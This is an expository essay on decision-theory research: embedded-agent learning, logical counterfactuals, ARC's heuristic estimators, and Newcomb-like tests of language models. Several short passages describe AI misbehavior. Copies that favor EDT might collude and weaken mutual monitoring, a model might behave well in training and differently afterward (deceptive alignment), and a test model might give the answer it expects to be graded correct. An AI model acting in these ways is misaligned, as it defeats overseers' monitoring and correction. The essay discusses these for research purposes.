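*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a class of environments that includes other agents reasoning about the same class. It proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. A Thompson sampler picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts on it for a while. But these agents were separate from their environments, and the only Nash equilibrium in the twin prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

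Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to universes that include the agent. They also offer an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. It works more like ordinary induction, but all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. With either oracle, the agents' own lists include universes that contain such agents. No computer can run these agents exactly. They also all consult the same oracle, so their agreement about one another is partly built in. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and would like to do without it.

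Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, was working on the same idea independently. A few months before the Google paper appeared, Wyeth (2025) combined evidential decision theory (EDT) with a predictor based on reflective oracles in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth* announced a fuller treatment of the oracles, with an application that suggests an embedded version of AIXI. One of the MUPI paper's authors wrote in a forum discussion of the paper that the team had been largely unaware of this work and now planned to collaborate with Wyeth.

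### What the agents converge to

Given a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the true probabilities. In a repeated game where everyone sees all moves and knows their own payoffs, the agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is best according to its conditional beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between twins is such an equilibrium if each twin believes that the other would defect if it defected itself.

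In the limit, agents that always cooperate give defection probability 0, so their beliefs about what would happen if they defected must be defined separately. Meulemans and colleagues define them as the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which defection has a small, shrinking probability. Their example puts all of that probability on both players defecting, which makes defecting worth 1 and cooperating worth 2. Their definition also allows a sequence that puts it all on one player defecting alone, but then defecting would be worth 3 and cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

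They also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all agents evaluate untaken actions by a common distribution over the universes they consider possible. If all agents start with the same prior, repeated play approaches an equilibrium of this kind. But in the definition itself, the distribution comes from outside and reflects relations between the agents that nature or a designer has imposed. For actions with probability 0, somebody therefore has to supply a distribution that serves much the same purpose as the graph of what depends on what in FDT, which somebody also has to supply.

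### Is this FDT without counterfactuals, or just EDT?

Meulemans and colleagues write that their agents "act as if their actions decide which universe they live in". Suppose every universe on the list is deterministic. When the agent considers an action, it discards the universes in which it does something else and averages the rewards in the rest. It then takes the action with the highest average. Its choice doesn't change which universe is real. If the real one is on the list, the agent's predictions eventually become indistinguishable from the truth.

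In their comparison, an FDT agent asks what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output, whereas a MUPI agent asks what is likely if it is running a program that gives that output. The second question involves no contradiction, because some universes on the list contain such a program.

The two questions can have different answers when the agent learns its own code. Suppose it reads a printout of its program and works out that the program defects. Its prior includes universes where agents see false printouts, so it can still condition on cooperating, but it would then conclude that the printout was wrong. Whether it should expect its twin to cooperate depends on how those universes work. Taylor's policy-dependent source code left a similar gap.

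Meulemans and colleagues describe the framework as a form of EDT. They considered FDT, but found it only distantly related to current prediction models and hard to formalize for an agent that acts repeatedly. A commenter on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a forum post about the paper, also called the framework a mathematically rigorous, embedded EDT, and noted that it is not very close to updateless decision theory because it updates on its observations.

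I agree with the commenter. Like other EDT agents, this one refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and pays in XOR blackmail. The theory doesn't separate the correlations FDT would count from those it would ignore. A prior can link the agent's policy to a gene or a lesion as easily as to a copy of its program, and the agent uses either link the same way. Conditional and counterfactual expectations agree here by definition, as Demski wanted, but the agent has no separate counterfactuals to use when the conditional expectations mislead it.

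An agent's behavior alone can't show that it is reasoning about similarity. Meulemans and colleagues construct an ordinary learner that stands outside its environment and suspects that the environment copies its moves. This learner cooperates with its twin under the same condition on α. It falsely believes that its choice causes the twin's choice, but nothing it observes would correct that belief.

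Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* also starts from a simplicity prior over complete histories of actions and observations, but adopts the opposite rule: "actions are interventions, not evidence". Its agents don't maximize reward, but a reward maximizer that followed this rule in the first row of the table above would expect its opponent to cooperate half the time whatever it did. Cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect. The simplicity prior therefore isn't enough to produce cooperation; the agent must also treat its own actions as evidence.

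I don't know of any detailed assessment by MIRI's former researchers of the comparison with FDT. In the January 2026 debate over Claude's constitution, the commenter who brought up the framework said they would love to see one.

### The five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge

The main text of the MUPI paper mentions neither problem, but the definitions have consequences for both. The agent doesn't search for proofs, so Löb's theorem can't lead it to take the $5. If it knows the payoffs, as in the repeated games above, it takes the $10.

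If the agent has to learn the payoffs, the failure can return. Suppose the agent has always taken the $5. The true universe is on its list, but the agent takes the $5 again in that universe, so it discards that universe when it considers taking the $10. The remaining universes fit the past but have the agent take the $10 this time. Suppose the ones where the $10 pays $10 have a total weight of 1 in a million, and the ones where it pays nothing have a total weight of 3 in a million. The agent then expects $2.50 from taking the $10, so it takes the $5 and learns nothing about what the $10 would have paid. A grain of truth doesn't help, because the true universe doesn't affect the agent's estimates for actions it never takes.

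Meulemans and colleagues prove a very general version of this. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent with a broad prior will sometimes experiment because it values the information, but not if it is convinced that deviating would be catastrophic. They add that their agent may be especially prone to such beliefs, since it can treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They suggest adapting Thompson sampling, but warn that random exploration can disable an agent, and they leave safe exploration as an open problem.

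In a version of Troll Bridge suited to this agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without having calculated that crossing is better. The payoffs are again 10 for crossing safely, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying. In this example, the true universe has a weight of 0.3, universes in which some other program crosses for a bad reason have a total weight of 0.1, and the rest are ignored.

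- If the agent in fact crosses, the true universe survives when it conditions on crossing. The value of crossing is (0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 10)/0.4 = 5, so it crosses and the bridge holds.
- If the agent in fact stays, it discards the true universe when it considers crossing. Only the explosions remain, the value of crossing is −10, and it stays.

Each outcome confirms the expectation that led to it, much as a Löbian proof makes itself true. These weights don't determine which outcome occurs. An agent that crosses avoids the Troll Bridge argument only because it doesn't reason by proof, so Demski's complaint about infra-Bayesian learners applies to it too.

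## How did research on logical uncertainty lead to heuristic arguments about neural networks?

An agent that predicts its own actions has to be uncertain about what some computations will output. MIRI's main theory of this uncertainty was logical induction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on a related question about neural networks. A trained network is a fixed computation, so its average output over a given range of inputs is a mathematical fact, but computing it exactly is usually infeasible. ARC's researchers try to estimate such facts by reasoning from the network's weights instead of running it on sample inputs.

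### What ARC took from logical induction

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the approach and compares it with earlier work. It cites logical induction and older proposals by Haim Gaifman, Marcus Hutter and Demski. It also cites a 2014 report on the subject that Christiano wrote and MIRI published, so he had already worked on MIRI's version of the problem.

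Their main complaint is that these systems mostly learn from instances. A reasoner that has seen a pattern hold for the first thousand numbers comes to expect it for the next one. But it wouldn't raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, just because it saw a good informal argument. It would first have to see arguments of that kind make good predictions. Christiano and colleagues think mathematicians have also learned from experience that a certain style of argument works, but nobody has written down its rules. Logical induction might therefore help judge a set of rules, but it doesn't provide one.

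They also set aside a property of logical inductors, which never give a statement probability 0 without a disproof. They find this property reasonable, but a reasoner with it gives every true statement a probability above 0, whether or not there is a reason the statement is true. That would hide the question that interests them most, whether every true mathematical pattern has a reason that someone could point out.

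They credit their central rule to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, not to anyone at MIRI. The documented connection to MIRI's work is therefore a shared problem and a researcher who had worked on both versions of it. ARC did not build on the logical induction algorithm.

Other similarities are weaker evidence. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it expects its estimate to be 2 too low, it should already have added 2. Logical inductors have a similar property. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains subjective probability as the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would give, which sounds like a price in a logical inductor's market. But both ideas are common in probability theory, and ARC could have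 arrived at them without MIRI.

### How an estimator revises its answer

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a number, whereas a proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and leaves the statement undecided if the proof is invalid. With no arguments, the estimator returns a default number, and each new argument can change its estimate.

The default comes from the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both by multiplying. Suppose we want to estimate how many primes x up to 100 have x + 2 prime as well. There are 25 primes up to 100, so a random number in this range is prime with probability 0.25. Multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or 6.25 pairs.

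This ignores that x and x + 2 are either both even or both odd. Both are odd half the time, whereas independence would make it a quarter, so the estimate doubles. Both avoid being multiples of 3 a third of the time, whereas independence would make it 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. Each further prime brings a smaller correction.

| Argument added | Correction | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
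| None | | 6.25 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 12.5 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 9.4 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 8.8 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | × 0.94 | 8.25 |

There are 8 such pairs, so the first correction, though valid, moved the estimate further from the truth. Since a valid correction can do this, unlike a valid proof, someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead an estimator. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opposing sides take turns presenting arguments doesn't always solve this.

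For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the default estimate is also 6.25. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the first correction reduces the estimate to 0. The only actual pair is 2 and 3.

Even an estimate of probability 1 can be overturned. Under the presumption of independence, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three of them below a million. A search finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under the same presumption. But every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

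In other cases a proof later supports the default. ARC's 2026 post treats whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors as a coin toss. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, over long ranges, the two kinds of number balance almost as well as heads and tails would. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

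Christiano and colleagues list six conditions for a good estimator:

1. Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
3. It respects proofs.
4. It ignores irrelevant arguments.
5. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, and neither does repeating one.
6. It presumes independence when it has no reason to do otherwise.

They knew of no estimator that meets all six, and their best candidate fails the third. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, the candidate sets it to 0. It estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42, but they didn't know how to make such guesses efficiently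 in general.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The same method works for networks. Most of ARC's examples use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take two independent inputs x₁ and x₂ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(0.6 x₁ + 0.8 x₂)
y  = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
```

To estimate the mean of y, we first presume that h₁ and h₂ are independent.

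1. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU to a standard normal quantity, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Its output therefore has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.
2. If the two outputs are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
3. We treat the difference as normal. Applying ReLU to a normal quantity with mean 0 gives a mean of 0.399 times its standard deviation, so the estimate is 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329.

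But both neurons depend on x₁, and the covariance of their inputs is 0.6. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the covariance of their outputs after the ReLU. Its first two terms are 0.6/4 + 0.6²/(4π) = 0.179, and the others add less than 0.001. Including this covariance lowers the variance of the difference to 0.682 − 2 × 0.179 = 0.324 and the estimate to 0.227.

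The true mean is 0.178. The remaining error arises because the difference isn't normally distributed, since it is exactly 0 on the 35% of inputs for which both hidden neurons output 0. Running the network on about 55 random inputs would typically be as accurate, so sampling is the better choice for a network this small. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of terms, which usually brings its input much closer to a normal distribution.

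### Why sampling isn't enough for alignment

Developers mostly judge a neural network by running it on examples, which tells them little about failures too rare to appear in those examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a plan in which one AI system checks another's outputs for signs of catastrophe, and developers train the system being checked to make catastrophes less likely. To do this, they need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even if no sample has shown one.

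Suppose the checker raises an alarm only if an output has three particular properties. Each occurs once in a million outputs, and we can tell from the structure of the two systems that the properties are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

ARC also hopes to detect when a model behaves as usual for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, a model might usually predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room, but one day make the same prediction because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. If developers had an explanation of the usual prediction, they could check whether it also accounts for the new one.

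For both purposes, ARC wants an estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it can't define exactly. Roughly, such an estimator never assumes that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the only argument available suggests that its average output is 0, and running it on 100 inputs gives 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the other million inputs.

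This looks unreasonable, since the network very probably does output 1 almost everywhere. ARC replies that if it does, there is a short explanation why, and that the estimator should change its answer when given that explanation. This strictness might help with a network that behaves well on tests and badly elsewhere, because the tested inputs aren't typical in that case.

### Rare outputs and short proofs

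The first experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. According to a summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, their method based on heuristic arguments did better than sampling but not better than red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that produce the rare output. The summary adds that red-teaming is insufficient in theory in some cases. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes how the team moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights.

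ARC also compared heuristic arguments with proofs. Jason Gross and colleagues had trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways. The most direct proof checks every possible input, so it is very long but gives the exact accuracy. The shorter proofs rely on understanding how the network works, and their bounds are looser.

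ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a heuristic explanation that roughly follows one of the shorter proofs but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds do. To see why, suppose a calculation leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1, in case all the signs agree. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.1. The heuristic estimate has no guarantee, though, and would be badly wrong if the signs all agreed for some reason nobody had noticed.

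### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025, ARC adopted a more definite goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any kind of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The task would be trivial if the explanation could just state the average output, so ARC requires the estimator to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network using the same explanation.

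In May 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues reached the goal for plain layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm extends the calculation for the two hidden neurons. Without running the network on any input, it tracks means, variances and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from normal.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and enough neurons per layer, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a small enough required error. They also tested ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The table shows the results for their best versions with 256 neurons per layer.

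| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's when the algorithm follows cumulants up to the fourth order |

A more sophisticated sampling method improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so it doesn't explain the gap in the shallower networks.

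The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that its average output was the probability of exceeding a threshold. With enough computation for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing 0 when that probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000, and it remained better than sampling and three other methods down to roughly 1 in 50 million.

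Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the answer has to be very precise. The comparison with sampling counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code a small share of the operations takes most of the time. Wu and colleagues also used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the algorithm's guarantees apply only to networks with random weights.

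### Trained networks

ARC has made much less progress on trained networks, which are the ones that matter for alignment. Training can build structure into the weights that shows up only in higher-order cumulants, so an estimator can't safely leave them out. In 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with a very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC also offered *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as test cases because nobody had yet explained how they work.

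ARC hopes to build the explanation during training by recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. Studying only the finished network may not be enough, because cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what the program does. If producing the explanation takes as many resources as the training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

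*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* expresses doubt that anyone could find the right explanations. A process that looks for reasons why a model performs well would not obviously explain a hidden tendency to scheme, since that tendency doesn't affect performance. The process would also have to avoid wasting effort on countless irrelevant features. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

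ARC's 2026 post, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the ideas about structure as half-baked because ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly "on the back burner" because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's methods also need a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot.

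Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding those explanations is much harder than finding the phenomena. He also thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

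### Do heuristic arguments use logical counterfactuals?

ARC continued the part of the older program that dealt with uncertainty. Its estimators don't need logical counterfactuals, because they estimate the average of what a network does on inputs it could actually receive. That average has one true value, which is unknown when the estimate is made.

The presumption of independence differs from a logical counterfactual, though the two can look alike because the presumption treats the primes as if they were random. An estimator should give up the presumption as soon as an argument contradicts it, while a theory of logical counterfactuals has to keep reasoning from a supposition that someone has refuted. Once an estimator that respects proofs has a proof that a program outputs 5, conditioning on an output of 10 again gives 0/0.

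Two ideas in the 2022 paper come closer to the older problem. Christiano and colleagues regard a circuit's definition as "logically upstream" of its individual outputs, and they want estimators that reason only from the definition to the outputs. Eisenstat's counterexample to proof length had depended on a step in the other direction, from an action back to the proof search that causes it. But Christiano and colleagues use this order only to decide which inferences an estimator may make, not to determine what else would change if something upstream were different.

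The other idea concerns Löb's theorem. An estimator might treat the existence of an argument for a claim as some reason to believe the claim, without giving a high probability to the conditional "if such an argument exists, the claim is true". Löb's theorem is about conditionals of that form, so it wouldn't obviously apply. An agent that reasoned this way might avoid the self-fulfilling proofs of the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. Christiano and colleagues speculate about an estimator that nobody has built, and they don't apply the idea to decisions.

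## Did any result about counterfactuals reach work on deep learning systems?

Besides the ideas about uncertainty that ARC took up, other parts of MIRI's program could have reached the people who train and test neural networks. Engineers might use a theorem or an algorithm to build or check a model. Someone might test a model on one of the old problems, or design an experiment around one of the old concepts. Researchers might also take the approach with them to other work.

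Something can pass one of these tests without being a result about counterfactuals. Newcomb's problem and the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) come from academic philosophy and predate MIRI, so a laboratory can use both without having learned anything from MIRI's program.

### A theorem about predictable learners

The theorem that most plausibly covers deep learning appears in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues. The paper begins with an example about self-driving cars. Suppose an experiment has a car drive cautiously on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and caution looks better because it prevents accidents. But once many such cars are on the road and known to be timid, other drivers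 cut them off. The experiment couldn't detect this drawback because it comes from the car's policy.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let rewards also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it picks its actions. They study value-based learners, which estimate the reward each action brings and, over time, come to almost always take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy converges, the final policy must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it is a best action, given how the environment responds to that policy.

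In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box but can't foresee the random draw. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 5 more.

| p | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that settles on this policy gets half the reward it could have had. Garrabrant had found the same failure in a logical inductor that explores, and Bell and colleagues show that it affects standard algorithms such as Q-learning. The theorem also covers learners whose estimates come from a neural network, provided the estimates become accurate once the policy has settled. A learner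 that stops exploring may keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out how much reward two-boxing would yield.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, with a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for meeting Death, the only ratifiable policy is to stay or flee with equal probability, which is also the best policy and gives an average reward of 5. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't mix evenly, so it keeps switching. Learners whose choice probabilities change more gradually can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to flee there two-thirds of the time, for an average of 6.67. In simulations, these learners reliably reached that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

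An older experiment seems to contradict the Newcomb result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple learners facing Newcomb's problem settled on the choice with the highest expected utility, not the CDT choice. The results probably differ because of what the predictor can foresee. As Bell and colleagues point out, the problem becomes an ordinary one if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, even when the agent chooses at random. One-boxing then pays more whenever the agent tries it.

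Bell and colleagues define the reward for every combination of an action and a policy, including actions the policy never takes. Their model therefore already contains the counterfactual rewards that an embedded agent would have to work out, so they didn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals. They took the idea of ratifiability from philosophers. They cite one paper co-written by a MIRI researcher, Demski, and nothing on functional decision theory (FDT).

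They hoped their results would help others design learners that detect and correct such failures. Aryal and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to build their infra-Bayesian agent, which so far handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change. ARC's estimators come closest to an algorithm for checking a network, but they don't use counterfactuals. None of these is yet a tool for building or checking a large model.

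### Newcomb-like questions for language models

Work on deep learning has made much more use of the old test problems. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, a co-author of the theorem, and several colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. Some questions test capability, such as by asking what CDT recommends in a given scenario, and have an agreed answer. Others test attitude by asking what one should do where decision theorists disagree. On 130 of these, a grader can mark an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favor EDT.

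Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports the same pattern on the same dataset. Letting a model think longer raised both its capability score and its agreement with EDT. Anthropic ran the test to learn how future systems might deal with copies of themselves. Models that favor EDT may cooperate without communicating, which could make it riskier to have one copy monitor another.

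The dataset has no labels for FDT, so Anthropic also read the model's reasoning. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | Chose the answer it attributed to FDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | 10 |

Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be toward FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. Only the 12 transcripts in the second row distinguish the two theories, and in all of them the model itself judged what FDT recommends.

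One of those 12 is a case of XOR blackmail in which the blackmailer demands $100 million and the scandal would cost $150 million. The model refuses to pay, for much the same reason as the infra-Bayesian homeowner with the termites. But it also identifies the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalls which answer they defend, and calls that the "expected answer", so we can't tell from the transcript whether the argument persuaded the model or it gave the answer it thought would be marked correct.

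This suggests a route that none of the four tests covers, which is that models can pick up views on decision theory from their training text without any engineer having read the papers. A lot of the text on the subject comes from MIRI and the forums around it. When asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 samples out of 100.

Nobody has established why more capable models move away from CDT. In a later analysis by the dataset's creators, the correlation between capability and disagreement with CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. The two figures would probably be closer if capability alone led models to the right theory. Some of the answers may also reflect deference to philosophers. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore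 what most philosophers think.

These questions also leave out the hardest part of the old problem, which is working out what depends on the agent's choice. Each question describes the predictor or the copy in words, so the model starts with that information, much as a person drawing the graph for FDT does.

### Experiments on similarity and training

An August 2026 experiment is closer to the question of how a model judges what depends on its choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

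With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, but its cooperation rate fell back to 0% as the score rose further.

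Kundu and colleagues describe this behavior with b, the probability that the other player would switch strategies if the agent did. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that expects mutual defection gains by switching to cooperation when b is above one half, the same threshold as for MUPI's agents. Meulemans has since worked on language models that infer similarity from records of past play.

The number b serves as a counterfactual, and the models accepted it without question. Their choices depended little or not at all on which test the score came from, although agreement on science questions is poor evidence of how another model will play the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. The models can reason from a dependence between their own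 choice and another's once told of it, but they seem bad at checking whether it exists, which is the part that MIRI's researchers never managed to formalize. Kundu and colleagues mention FDT in a footnote about the possibility that two agents' actions are logically linked, but they build their own account on EDT and game theory.

Training can push a model in the other direction. The system card cites an argument that reinforcement learning favors CDT, because many of its algorithms reinforce the actions that cause high reward. A small experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6 supports this. The model played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the others in its group, and reinforced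 the answers that beat the group's average.

If a share c of the group cooperates, a cooperator averages 2c − 1 and a defector averages 2c. Defecting always scores 1 higher, so training makes it more common, although the group's average is c and falls to 0 as cooperation disappears. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way.

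Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since Kimi's training adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. But the training pressure is the same as in their Newcomb's problem. The experimenters note that developers are unlikely to train on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma, and that the effect could be much weaker in more realistic training.

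When ratings determine the reward, the rater's decision theory may matter too. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximizes the score it gets from an overseer, and points out that this involves both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer scores a choice in Newcomb's problem without looking inside the box. If the overseer reasons by EDT, one-boxing gets the higher score, and even an agent that follows CDT will take one box to earn it.

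One-boxing has also become a routine test behavior in work that has little to do with decision theory. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies a method of changing a model's behavior by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, and "one-box-tendency" is one of the behaviors it covers. The instructions for producing examples describe one-boxers as people who trust predictive systems, and two-boxers as skeptics who want an immediate, certain reward. These descriptions leave out the philosophical disagreement, since a follower of CDT can trust the predictor completely and still take both boxes.

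### Researchers who moved, and what they took along

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant, Joar Skalse and two others, is the best example of agent foundations research reaching machine learning, but it doesn't involve counterfactuals. It considers a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Such a model might behave well during training so that training doesn't change its objective, and behave differently later. *Embedded Agency* had discussed the same danger under the heading of subsystem alignment. Hubinger later joined Anthropic and worked on experiments with language models trained to hide bad behavior.

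The argument needs only the claim that if the model misbehaved now, training would change its weights. This is an ordinary causal conditional and involves no contradiction. If the model can't tell training from deployment, a Newcomb-like question arises, because the same computation produces its output in both. But a model that reasons by CDT has a motive to behave well as long as it thinks it may be in training, and one that reasons by FDT has a motive to adopt good behavior as its policy for both. The paper shares one author with *Embedded Agency* and another with the 2021 theorem, but its argument doesn't depend on any work on logical counterfactuals.

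Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, came closer to bringing decision theory itself into machine learning. His early work extended CDT and EDT to agents that act repeatedly inside their environment. He found that EDT then has two versions, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole policy as evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later used causal influence diagrams to study agents that interfere with their own reward signal. These diagrams add decisions and goals to Pearl's causal graphs. They show which physical events an agent could influence, and the person who draws them decides where the arrows go, so Everitt and colleagues could use causal counterfactuals without solving the problem of logical ones.

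Other careers are weaker evidence. Jan Leike wrote *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with two MIRI researchers and later led alignment research at OpenAI, but the work there on training models with human feedback did not use reflective oracles. The MUPI paper, by researchers at Google, went in the opposite direction and brought questions from machine learning to the older theory.

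### What people had expected

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, predicted much of this in 2017. Open Philanthropy had recently given MIRI a grant. MIRI's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty was part of what Dewey called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe good reasoning in a complete and principled way. Dewey estimated that if this work matured while people did little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned AI. Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10% to account for the other research people would do.

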